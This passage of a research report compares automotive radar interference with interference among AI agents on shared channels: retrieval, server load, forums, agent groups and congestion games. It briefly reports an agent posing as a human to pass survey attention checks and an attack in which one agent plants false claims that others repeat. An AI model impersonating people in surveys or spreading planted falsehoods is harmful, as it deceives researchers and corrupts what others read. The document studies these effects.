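Here erfc is the complementary error function, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0, and C grows with the square of the target's distance. Doubling that distance therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the number of cars. Transmitting power does not appear in the formula. If every radar transmits more strongly, no radar gains, because the echoes and the interference increase by the same factor.

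The number of radars per metre of road that transmit and detect their targets is ξλ·erfc(Cξλ). As more radars transmit, this number rises to a peak and then falls, like useful traffic in ALOHA. At the peak, 45% of the transmitting radars detect their targets, compared with 37% of packets that get through in ALOHA. If the number of cars doubles, each radar has to transmit half as often to keep the number of successful radars at its peak.

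That holds for a target at a fixed distance. When a radar only has to detect the next car ahead, its target gets closer as traffic gets denser, which makes the echo much stronger. Al-Hourani and colleagues found that the best share of time for a radar to spend transmitting then rises with traffic density. How badly crowding affects a radar therefore depends partly on which targets it has to detect.

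Kui, Huang and Feng (2021), in *Interference Analysis for mmWave Automotive Radar Considering Blockage Effect*, added blocking. On a two-lane road, they assume that an oncoming radar is harmless if another car is within a short distance l in front of it. For cars 2 metres wide and a 15-degree beam, l is 7.6 metres. If interference can come from a stretch of road of length D, the expected number of unblocked interferers is

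λ_I·D·e^(−λ_B·l)

where λ_I is the density of interfering cars and λ_B that of blocking cars. Kui and colleagues vary these two densities separately. But on a real road the same cars do both, so the densities rise together and the formula takes the same form as G·e^(−G). The number of interferers then peaks at one car every 7.6 metres, which is almost bumper to bumper. In the 2024 simulations direct interference fell at much lower densities, between one car every 50 metres and one every 22 metres in each lane. A likely reason is that those simulations include cars anywhere along the line of sight, and on six lanes.

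Cities need a different model because cars there drive on many intersecting streets. In *Impact of Urban Street Geometry on the Detection Probability of Automotive Radars*, Shah, Kumar and Ghatak (2023) place streets at random, then place cars at random along them, to estimate the average number of interferers from the density of streets and cars. *Modeling and Statistical Characterization of Large-Scale Automotive Radar Networks* (2024) uses a similar model, in which the chance of detecting a target varies by about 40% between the city centre and the outskirts, and by 30% between peak and off-peak hours. A single figure for a whole city could therefore be quite inaccurate for a particular street or time of day.

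### What a similar law for other transmitters would need

Writing such a law for another population, such as AI agents that send requests to the same server, would require knowing how many transmitters are in range of a given receiver. That number can be far smaller than the population, as on the crowded highway, and can even fall as the population grows.

One would also need to know the chance that two transmissions overlap, which depends on how often each transmitter uses the channel. When Bazzi and colleagues cut the share of time that each radar transmits from 50% to 25%, the average time between failures increased about tenfold.

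In the worked example, ten interferers in a 1.5 GHz band cause three losses in a row with a probability of 0.27, close to the 0.24 for twenty interferers in the full 3 GHz band. The probability depends roughly on the number of transmitters relative to the size of the channel, so the channel has to grow as fast as the number of transmitters to keep failures constant.

The last quantity is how much loss the receiver can tolerate. Bazzi and colleagues describe their 5% limit as conservative, and Miccoli and colleagues later used 20%. In the worked example, raising the limit from 5% to 20% lowers the chance of failure with ten interferers from 0.056 to 0.022.

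For corner radars, a small change in the tolerated share of spoiled chirps can decide whether interference is a problem at all. Their chirps cover 1,500 MHz, but the receiver processes only 100 MHz of that. Even an interferer that overlaps for a whole frame therefore spoils only about 83 of the 1,555 chirps, just over the 5% limit of 78. Raising the limit to 10% nearly eliminates failures in the model, partly because the formula checks interferers one at a time. Two or three together could still spoil 10% of the chirps.

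All these formulas also assume that transmitters choose independently. The 16 AI agents in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues did not choose independently. All of them tried server A first, which would happen in about one in 65,000 runs if each agent tossed a coin.

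## The channels AI agents share and what has been measured on them

Engineers can switch on 5, 15 and then 30 radars and measure the noise each time. Researchers have made few comparable measurements with AI agents. They usually vary or count something else, such as the share of AI-written pages in a collection or the number of requests to a website. None of the studies below measures how observation quality changes as the number of agents grows on a live channel, such as a search engine or a public forum. The closest are laboratory studies of groups of up to 12 agents.

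| Channel | Who writes to it | Who reads it | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and document collections | People and AI models | People, chatbots and agents | False content, loss of variety |
| Websites under heavy traffic | Owners write the pages, but every visitor adds load | People, agents and crawlers | Slow, missing or blocked pages |
| Bug reports, peer review, surveys | People and agents | Mostly people | Overload, false content |
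| Social networks for agents | Agents, often steered by people | Agents and people | False content |
| Conversations within a group of agents | The agents in the group | The same agents | False content, loss of variety |

Ezaki and colleagues' experiments with servers and roads are still the main evidence on reports that become false once everyone acts on them.

### AI-written text in search results

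When a chatbot or agent searches the web, it reads a handful of pages and bases its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some of those pages are now written by other AI models. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, took the pages that ChatGPT cited in answering about 1,000 questions and ran them through GPTZero, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. In June the share was 45.8% for questions that compare things, such as the best restaurants in a city, and 27.5% for general advice. Detectors make mistakes, so the rise from January to June is probably more reliable than either month's figure.

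An AI-written page is not necessarily a worse page. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested this by varying the AI share directly. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and found ten web pages for each through Google. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 more articles per question, each by merging several of the real pages, as a content farm might. The researchers added these articles one at a time. A search program picked the ten best matches, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from those. With a standard keyword search, the results were:

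| AI share of the collection | AI share of the top ten results | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% |

The AI-written articles displaced real pages from the top ten results. Once they made up half of the collection, each was about twice as likely as a real page to rank there. Accuracy barely changed, probably because 67% of the AI-written articles were correct, compared with 52% of the real pages. The pattern was much the same when a language model ranked the documents instead, with accuracy between 68 and 71%.

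The team also tried articles in which the model had replaced names and numbers with false ones, so that only 38% were correct. When these made up two-thirds of the collection, they filled 19% of the top ten places in the keyword search, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. That fall may be mostly chance, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points. The answering model also hardly ever cited the misleading articles. When a language model did the ranking, accuracy varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though almost none of the misleading articles reached the top ten.

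AI-written text can also be useful. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) describes deliberately adding it to a collection to give a search engine relevant documents to rank near the top of its results.

Yu and colleagues tested only one generation of copying. In their main test, the model wrote its articles from pages that Google had found, not from its own earlier articles. On the open web, a model may summarise a page that another model wrote from a third model's answer. Druck and Smith simulated repeated copying like this. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The researchers had it expand one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the original pages with that article and asked the question again, for 20 rounds. They counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things.

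With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat, 3% of the comparison questions had collapsed before any swap, 23% after one swap, and 88% by the end. In a more realistic version, the new articles joined a growing collection and competed with the original pages in a search, and 77% of the comparison questions ended in collapse. Across all versions and models, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations collapsed. No collapse occurred in a control test without self-written articles.

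One question asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a site for live video. At first the ten answers all differed. After five rounds they all named the same people, including one who had originally appeared in only half of the answers. Others whom the model had often mentioned were gone. The researchers ran the same question nine times and got different final lists, so chance partly determines which names remain. The models also cited their own writing more often than its share of the pages would predict, even after the researchers allowed for quality.

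In these simulations, AI output degrades what an AI model later reads by making it less varied. Druck and Smith did not measure accuracy, and a question about the best streamers has no single right answer. Still, an agent that checked its answer by asking again, or by asking other agents, would find perfect agreement and might take that as confirmation. The simulations probably exaggerate how fast variety would collapse on the real web, because in each one a single model wrote every new article and people added nothing.

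Neither team varied the number of agents. Converting a share of AI-written text into a number of agents would require knowing how much each agent publishes and how often search engines show that text. Output differs between agents, since a single content farm may add many pages while agents that only read add none.

### Websites under agent traffic

An agent that only reads still puts load on the server. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, handled more than 129 million requests per second at peak in 2025. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half of the traffic to the sites it serves is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part.

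A press report, *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026), attributed 57.4% of web traffic to agents and 42.6% to people. But the larger figure appears to cover bots of every kind, including the crawlers that search engines have used for decades. According to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*, it also counts only requests for web pages, which leaves out video, games and mobile apps. The same article puts AI bots at an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025. For AI bots alone to make more requests than people, that share would have had to grow about tenfold within months. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who announced the crossover in June, called the data "a bit messy".

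Many AI bots collect pages for training models rather than doing a task for a user. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that, among crawlers whose purpose the company could identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. The security company HUMAN Security attributes 67.5% of all AI traffic to training crawlers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. It also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown about 80-fold (7,851%) in a year, evidently from a small base.

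All these figures measure load on servers and do not show that any agent received a slower, older or less complete page because other agents were visiting. GitHub's overloads are closer to such evidence because automated jobs did wait or fail, but GitHub did not say how much of the load came from agents.

Whether extra visits do harm depends on how close a server is to its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and a single server takes a randomly varying time over each. The average time until a visitor has a response is

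1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests that the server can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. A server that can handle 100 requests per second takes 20 milliseconds on average at half load, 100 milliseconds at 90% load and a full second at 99%. Doubling a small number of agents therefore changes almost nothing, while a few more agents near the limit can slow the site for everyone. Radar noise, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to the number of interferers.

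Agents can also lose information when site owners react to heavy traffic. Cloudflare now sells owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. If an owner blocks all agents because some of them visit too often, the others lose access too. This would fit the definition of mutual interference, although a person makes the decision that causes the loss. The traffic figures do not measure how often this happens.

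### Queues for human attention

Surveys, bug reports and peer review all depend on people who can read only a limited amount. When agents write to these channels, they usually harm those people most.

For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answers online surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. This result shows that agents could contaminate surveys unnoticed, but not how many already do.

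The effect of a given share of agents is easy to work out. Suppose that half of the public supports a proposal and that a share s of the survey's answers comes from agents that all support it. The survey will then report support of

50% + 50% × s

If agents make up 5% of respondents, the result is 52.5%. The error grows in proportion to the agents' share, and a larger sample does not reduce it if that share stays the same. Agents that answered independently and had the same range of opinions as the public would cause no such shift. The published result first misleads the survey's authors and their human readers, then any agent that later reads it.

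Poor AI-written bug reports mostly waste people's time. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of poor AI-written submissions. Volunteers had to read each report before they could dismiss it. In peer review, a similar concern is that AI-written reviews could lead to worse judgements of papers. Pangram Labs, which makes a detector of AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. This estimate does not show how many papers were judged less well, because an AI-written review may be sound.

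In these cases the known harm is to people. Agents would be affected too if, for example, a project used one to sort its bug reports and it missed a real flaw among hundreds of invented ones. The server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is closer to mutual interference, because the agents themselves lost time when others crowded the queue.

### Social networks for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum where AI agents post and comment and people are supposed only to read. Agents write most of what other agents see there, so it seems well suited to studying interference, although the security company Wiz found that people could post as agents. Moltbook soon reported about 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each.

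The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how many independent writers there are, and to how many writers affect a given reader, because an agent reads only the few posts that the site shows it. Counts of accounts and posts also do not measure whether readers end up better or worse informed. To measure interference on such a forum, one could give agents questions with known answers, let some of them read the forum first, and compare the results as the number of active accounts grows.

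### Groups that talk only to themselves

Laboratory experiments can control what each agent reads. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic or task. The agents could draw on their earlier conversation but received no outside input.

To track what the agents talked about, the researchers converted the text of every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the distance between two embeddings as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so two texts with nearly the same meaning have a distance close to 0.

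The conversations soon stopped moving away from where they began. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192, although the agents kept using new words. Kong and colleagues also compared AI conversations with human discussions on Reddit that started from the same questions. The human discussions moved an average of 0.14 further from their starting point.

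The researchers then varied the number of agents. The table gives the average change in distance from the start, compared with a group of three.

| Model | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.049 | −0.037 | −0.036 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.004 | +0.084 | −0.018 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.071 | −0.075 | not tested |
| Phi-4 | −0.061 | −0.049 | −0.020 |

None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The single agent had only its own earlier output to reread, yet its text also moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off. An agent can therefore produce the plateau just by rereading its own output, and group size had no consistent further effect in the experiment.

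Each model had only three runs for most group sizes, so the variation between runs could easily hide a modest effect, such as a change of 0.05, about a quarter of the typical distance. The test with ten agents was weaker still, with two runs per model and only 30 rounds because of the cost.

Kong and colleagues also measured how much separate runs differed from one another. Some of these differences changed significantly with group size, but not in a consistent direction. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, single agents produced more similar runs than groups of three. Larger groups also produced more similar runs than groups of three in some cases, namely groups of five with Phi-4 and groups of ten with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini.

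Other changes to the set-up did not reliably help. Neither combining models from different families nor raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, widened the range of the conversation. With Phi-4, the vocabulary was 36 times as large at the highest temperature as at the lowest, but the conversation's distance from its start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds shifted the conversation only briefly.

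These agents had nothing outside the conversation to observe, so the experiment cannot show that they spoiled one another's observations. It suggests that a forum on which agents mainly answer one another could grow much longer without becoming much more informative. On a real forum, agents also bring in news, files and the results of their work. The text inserted in the experiment is a poor stand-in for such material because it was unrelated to the conversation.

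### False claims in groups of 3 to 12 agents

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) also measured accuracy. Groups of agents, built on three different models, answered 1,317 factual questions. After each round, every agent read the previous answers from the agents connected to it and answered again. A program split the answers into single claims and checked each one. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that were false and unsupported.

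Without outside interference, groups of six agents stayed accurate, with a hallucination rate of 0.6% in both the first and fifth rounds. When one of the six introduced planted false claims, the rate rose from 8.2% to 14.6% over five rounds. The agents had passed on planted falsehoods, much as in the debates run by Becker and colleagues. Agents can thus harm other agents by repeating what they have read, but here the harm began with an attack rather than ordinary use.

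Jamshidi then varied the size of the group under attack.

| Agents | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 83.6% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 11.8% | 81.2% | 1.08 |
| 9 | 13.9% | 78.9% | 1.19 |
| 12 | 15.7% | 76.8% | 1.31 |

The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is here roughly the number of further agents that adopt a false claim from each agent that holds it. Above 1, a claim can keep spreading by itself, and the groups crossed that threshold between three and six agents. The hallucination rate grew much more slowly. Quadrupling the number of agents multiplied it by 1.7, and each additional three agents added slightly less than the previous three. There is no sign of the steep, cubic initial growth in the radar failure model by Bazzi and colleagues.

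In groups of six, the hallucination rate rose from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten. Repeated rereading thus raised the rate about as much as a fourfold increase in group size did. But Jamshidi did not test a single agent rereading its own answers for ten rounds, so it is unclear how much of that rise required other agents.

In another test, however, a lone agent had a hallucination rate of 13.1% and an accuracy of 79.1%, both slightly worse than for the group of six. Discussion can correct errors as well as spread them. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the figures for the group of six are the same as those for the group under attack, and it is unclear whether the lone agent also faced planted claims. Some of Jamshidi's other figures are also inconsistent. For example, the hallucination rate for undisturbed groups is 0.6% in one table and 1.8% in another. The upward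 trend with group size is therefore more informative than the exact values.

A defence that checked claims, gave less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily excluded the worst of them reduced the hallucination rate at every group size. With the defence, the rate still rose from 5.7% with three agents to 9.6% with twelve, the same 1.7-fold increase as without it.

Part of the effect of group size may come from how many others each agent reads. Under attack, six agents connected in a ring had a hallucination rate of 9.1%, compared with 12.6% when every agent read every other. An agent in a ring reads at most two others, as does an agent in a group of three, where the rate was 9.4%. If so, the relevant number is how many others each agent reads, much as a radar is affected only by the transmitters whose signals reach it.

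## Why similar agents interfere more

AI agents built on the same language model often make the same choice at the same moment, which breaks the assumption of independence behind the radar formulas. Matching radar chirps can produce ghost targets, whereas similar agents repeat one another's errors, so a hundred reports may contain little more information than three. Similar agents also react alike to the same news and crowd into the same place.

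### What "similar" means

Two agents can run the same model, receive the same input, have the same response probabilities or make the same errors. Any one of these can be true without the others. Copies of one model may answer differently because they have read different things. Two agents that each choose an answer by tossing a fair coin have the same response probabilities but give the same answer only half the time. Models from different developers can make the same error.

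Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measure similarity between agents by their agreement rate, the chance that two agents independently give the same answer:

agreement rate = Σ p(a)·q(a)

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the first and second agent give answer a, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The probabilities depend on both the model and its input. Two agents that each choose server A with probability 0.9 and server B with probability 0.1 agree 82% of the time. Two agents that run the same model on the same input agree every time if the model always gives the same answer to that input. Constant agreement is ideal when agents need to match, but it is the worst case when they need to differ.

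Agreement alone does not show whether agents share errors, since two agents that are always right also always agree. Judging how much a group of agents knows requires the correlation of their errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the agents always err together.

### The effective number of observers

Suppose that N agents each estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance s², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of the N estimates then has variance

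s²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

The average of n independent estimates would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent observers that the group is worth:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3. Adding more agents never raises this count above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

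The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. An agent that finds nine matching answers on a message board may therefore have good reason to believe them, but much less reason than if the answers were independent.

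The formula describes averages and does not determine how often all the agents are wrong at once. That rate can vary even among three agents that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two agents' errors. If the errors are fully independent, all three agents are wrong in one case out of eight. If the number of wrong agents is always odd, with each combination equally likely, all three are wrong in one case out of four. If the number is always even, again with each combination equally likely, the three are never all wrong together.

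Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the effective number can understate the risk that all members of a group fail together.

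### How often different models make the same error

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, according to Kohli, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

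Models from the same family share more errors than models from different families, but the difference can be small. In a test of 15 models on mixed questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether a second model from another family catches more errors. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. If two readers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

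p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two readers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the share accepted by both would be 4%. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that share to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. But if the second reader in the less correlated pair accepts 25% of false claims, the share is 9.5%.

The measured result was similar. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate partner may therefore help catch more false content than one from a different developer.

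### Games in which the rarer choice wins

Similar agents waste information when they share errors, and they can also change the situation they are trying to predict when they make the same decisions. The standard example is the El Farol problem, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. If they all make the same prediction from past attendance, it will be wrong, because they all go when they expect the bar to be quiet and all stay home when they expect a crowd.

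*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) traces the problem to W. Brian Arthur and its formal version, the minority game, to Challet and Zhang. In each round, an odd number of players choose one of two sides at the same time. Those on the less popular side gain a point and the others lose one. Before choosing, everyone sees which side won the last few rounds.

With 11 players, at most five can win, so the best possible average score is −0.09 per round. Players who choose by coin toss average −0.25. Chong and colleagues had groups of 11 AI agents play 100 rounds and scored the last 50. Groups built on Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, about the same as coin-tossers, while groups built on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −0.40.

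The Pro agents did worse because they tended to choose the same side. They did not communicate, but they all saw the same history and interpreted it in much the same way. If each agent has probability q of choosing the side that a common rule favours, the correlation between any two agents' choices is (2q − 1)². The researchers estimated q at 0.74 for Pro, which gives a correlation of 0.22. The measured correlation between Pro agents was 0.22 to 0.25 in groups that mixed the two models and 0.16 in all-Pro groups.

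Correlation makes the crowd swing more widely between the two sides. If both sides are equally popular over time, the variance of the difference between them is

1 + (N − 1)ρ

times what it would be with coin-tossers. This is also the denominator of the effective-number formula, so the same correlation that makes a group less informative also makes its behaviour less stable. For 11 agents with a correlation of 0.16, the variance is 2.6 times as large.

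The effect grows with the size of the group. Among 1,000 coin-tossers, the number who get heads typically varies by about 16 around the average of 500. With a correlation of 0.16 between any two tosses, it would vary by about 200. A server or road that easily handles 1,000 independent users could be overwhelmed by 1,000 similar agents making the same number of requests.

The mixed groups also show how an advantage can disappear as more agents share it. A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents scored 0.11 more per round than they did. The advantage was gone with two or three Pro agents, and six Pro agents scored 0.33 less than the others. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so whenever all six choose the same side, they all lose. These results come from one to three runs of each group, and the single Pro agent's advantage could be chance.

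### One warning on two roads

In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, all 50 agents were built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and chose between the two roads on each of 60 simulated days. If n of the N drivers took a road, the journey took

20 + 80n/N

minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and tossing coins gives an average of 60.8. Each agent saw its own roads and journey times for the previous five days, along with the day's broadcast. There were four kinds of broadcast, with ten runs of each.

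The researchers split the cost of congestion into two parts. Let f be the share of agents that choose the road that was quieter the day before. The average journey time is then

60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets is the loss from a steady bias towards or away from that road, and the second is the loss from day-to-day variation.

| Broadcast | Average journey (minutes) | Agents choosing the previously quieter road | Minutes due to bias | Minutes due to variation |
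|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% | 34 | 0.1 |
| Yesterday's journey times | 71 | 69% | 6 | 5 |
| Tip naming the quieter road | 64 | 54% | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip plus warning | 95 | 4% | 34 | 0.2 |

The journey times are medians and the other figures are means, so the rows do not add up exactly.

Without a broadcast, the agents moved from one road to the other almost all together. One day in one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 ended up on the same road. Because the agents all used the same model, almost all of them made the same choice despite their different experiences.

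The warning that many drivers would switch kept nearly all the agents on the crowded road, apparently because they expected others to leave. With 47 agents on that road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone, but few did. When the researchers extended the ten runs to 100 days, the crowd never broke up. In one run they examined, 89% of the reasons agents gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

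Adding yesterday's journey times to the warning reduced the average only from 95 to 86 minutes. Giving the warning to only some of the agents worked better. When 12 of the 50 received the warning and the rest received journey times, the average was 64 minutes, compared with 71 when all 50 received only journey times. The agents that avoided the quieter road made up for the excess of agents that chose it.

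Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reacted in the same direction but less strongly. The warning cut the share choosing the quieter road from about a quarter to 13% in both. The delay from bias rose by 11 to 13 minutes, but the delay from variation fell by 5 to 10 minutes, so journeys lengthened by only about 3 minutes with Claude and 5 with Gemini. None of these groups met the researchers' definition of locking onto one road, which required that no more than 20% of agents switch per day. Three of the five Claude groups missed this limit by less than one percentage point. Claude's journeys were also already long with the tip alone, at 86 minutes.

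More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-6 Luna. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its journeys under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes, and no group locked onto one road. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road in all ten runs, even the five that had only the tip.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for short journeys. These groups averaged 62 minutes both with yesterday's journey times and with the tip and warning. GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's journey times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

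People balanced the roads by behaving differently from one another. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, and on average they followed it 51% of the time. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 11 of 120 people. However, only the agents' instructions asked them to consider how other drivers might react.

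Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents under the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Group | Agents' average journey | People's average journey | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

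People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, they chose it 91% of the time. They could do little more to shorten the average trip, which is still 70 minutes when all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other. The group average also hides how unevenly the crowding affected travel times. A person who had delegated the choice to one of these 15 agents would have spent almost twice as long on the road as someone who chose for themselves.

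### A forecast defeated by its readers

Every agent received the same broadcast intact, and the road it named had been quieter the day before. But the forecast failed because the agents acted on it.

The tip was therefore sound, and only the forecast counts as degraded input. Radar interference has already spoiled the measurement by the time the signal reaches the receiver, whereas here the damage came later, from the decisions of everyone who had read the message. A cleaner channel would not have helped, because the same agents would still have received the same forecast.

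Poor observation only partly explains the agents' long journeys. Each agent's own record showed that its road was slow, and in one version the broadcast also showed that the other road was much faster. Most agents still stayed on the slow road. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that similar agents make the same poor decision than that they lack the information to make a better one.

### Would a mix of models solve the problem?

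If agents interfere with one another because they think alike, the obvious remedy is to use different models. Ballestero and colleagues provide the best evidence for this remedy. They asked 16 models to name, for example, any city in the world, with a reward for answering differently from another player. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 8% averaged over all pairs of models and 4% for people. Copies often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but frequently picked the same obscure thing. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy lowered agreement by only about two percentage points.

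A mix of models may help less when there are only two roads or two servers to choose from. Models with different habits can name different cities, but with two roads, mixing them helps only if some tend to choose one road and some the other. Mixing warned and unwarned agents worked because the two groups tended to choose differently, although all of them ran the same model.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) compared mixed and identical groups of seven agents that competed for a limited resource. When fewer than about half the agents could use it at once, identical agents that learned from their results overloaded it most, agents that each decided by an independent coin toss overloaded it least, and mixed groups fell in between. When more than about half could use it, mixed groups that learned did best. The models were tiny by current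 standards, and Johnson calculated the results for the coin-tossing agents and the identical learners instead of running them, so the ranking may not hold for today's agents.

Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Under the warning, 4% of GPT agents and 13% of Claude and Gemini agents chose the quieter road. If a group contained equal numbers of each and none changed its behaviour, about 10% would choose that road and the average journey would take about 86 minutes. That is shorter than the GPT groups' 95 minutes but still far from 60, because most agents of all three models would choose the other road. Agents in a real mix might adapt to one another, as the people did, and shorten the average journey further.

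## Reducing interference without coordination

A radar or an AI agent can reduce interference on its own by changing when or where it uses a shared channel. Engineers call this uncoordinated mitigation because the devices exchange no messages and follow no common plan. A manufacturer could add it to its own radars without waiting for the rest of the industry, whereas Bazzi and colleagues expect agreement on common rules to take several years. Most of these methods spread activity randomly across the channel, so they help only if the channel has spare capacity.

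### Six ways to choose a frequency

A radar's chirp usually covers only part of the available band, so the radar must choose which part to use. Bazzi et al. and Miccoli et al. between them compare six rules for making this choice.

| Rule | What the radar does |
|---|---|
| Fixed frequency | Picks a random frequency once and keeps it |
| Frame hopping | Picks a new random frequency before every frame |
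| Chirp hopping | Picks a new random frequency before every chirp |
| Compass rule | Hops only within the part of the band that belongs to the direction it faces |
| Pause sensing | Measures interference on its own frequency between frames, and picks a new random frequency if the total power exceeds a threshold |
| Chirp counting | Counts the spoiled chirps in each frame, and picks a new random frequency if the count reaches a limit |

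Keeping a fixed frequency is probably closest to what radars on the market do now. Chirp hopping is still hard to build. The compass rule requires all radars to use the same assignment of directions to parts of the band, but they do not have to exchange messages on the road.

### Hopping every frame or every chirp

With frame hopping, the radar picks one random frequency for the whole frame. It usually loses the frame if another radar is using that frequency, and loses nothing if not. With chirp hopping, the radar loses a few chirps in many frames, which does no harm as long as the number lost in each frame stays below the limit.

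This works in the earlier front-radar example when the radars share a 3 GHz band. While both radars are transmitting, an interferer spoils each of the victim's chirps with probability 0.028 (0.052 for a clash in frequency times 0.53 for a clash in time). Even if the two frames overlap completely, the victim loses about 55 of its 2,000 chirps, which is below the limit of 100.

In a 1.5 GHz band, the chance of a frequency clash rises to 0.108, and a complete overlap costs about 115 chirps. A single interferer then spoils about 14% of the victim's frames under chirp hopping, compared with 10% under frame hopping. With ten interferers, the formulas by Bazzi and colleagues give these chances of losing three frames in a row:

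| Rule | 1.5 GHz band | 3 GHz band |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Frame hopping | 0.27 | 0.056 |
| Chirp hopping | 0.45 | Almost 0 |

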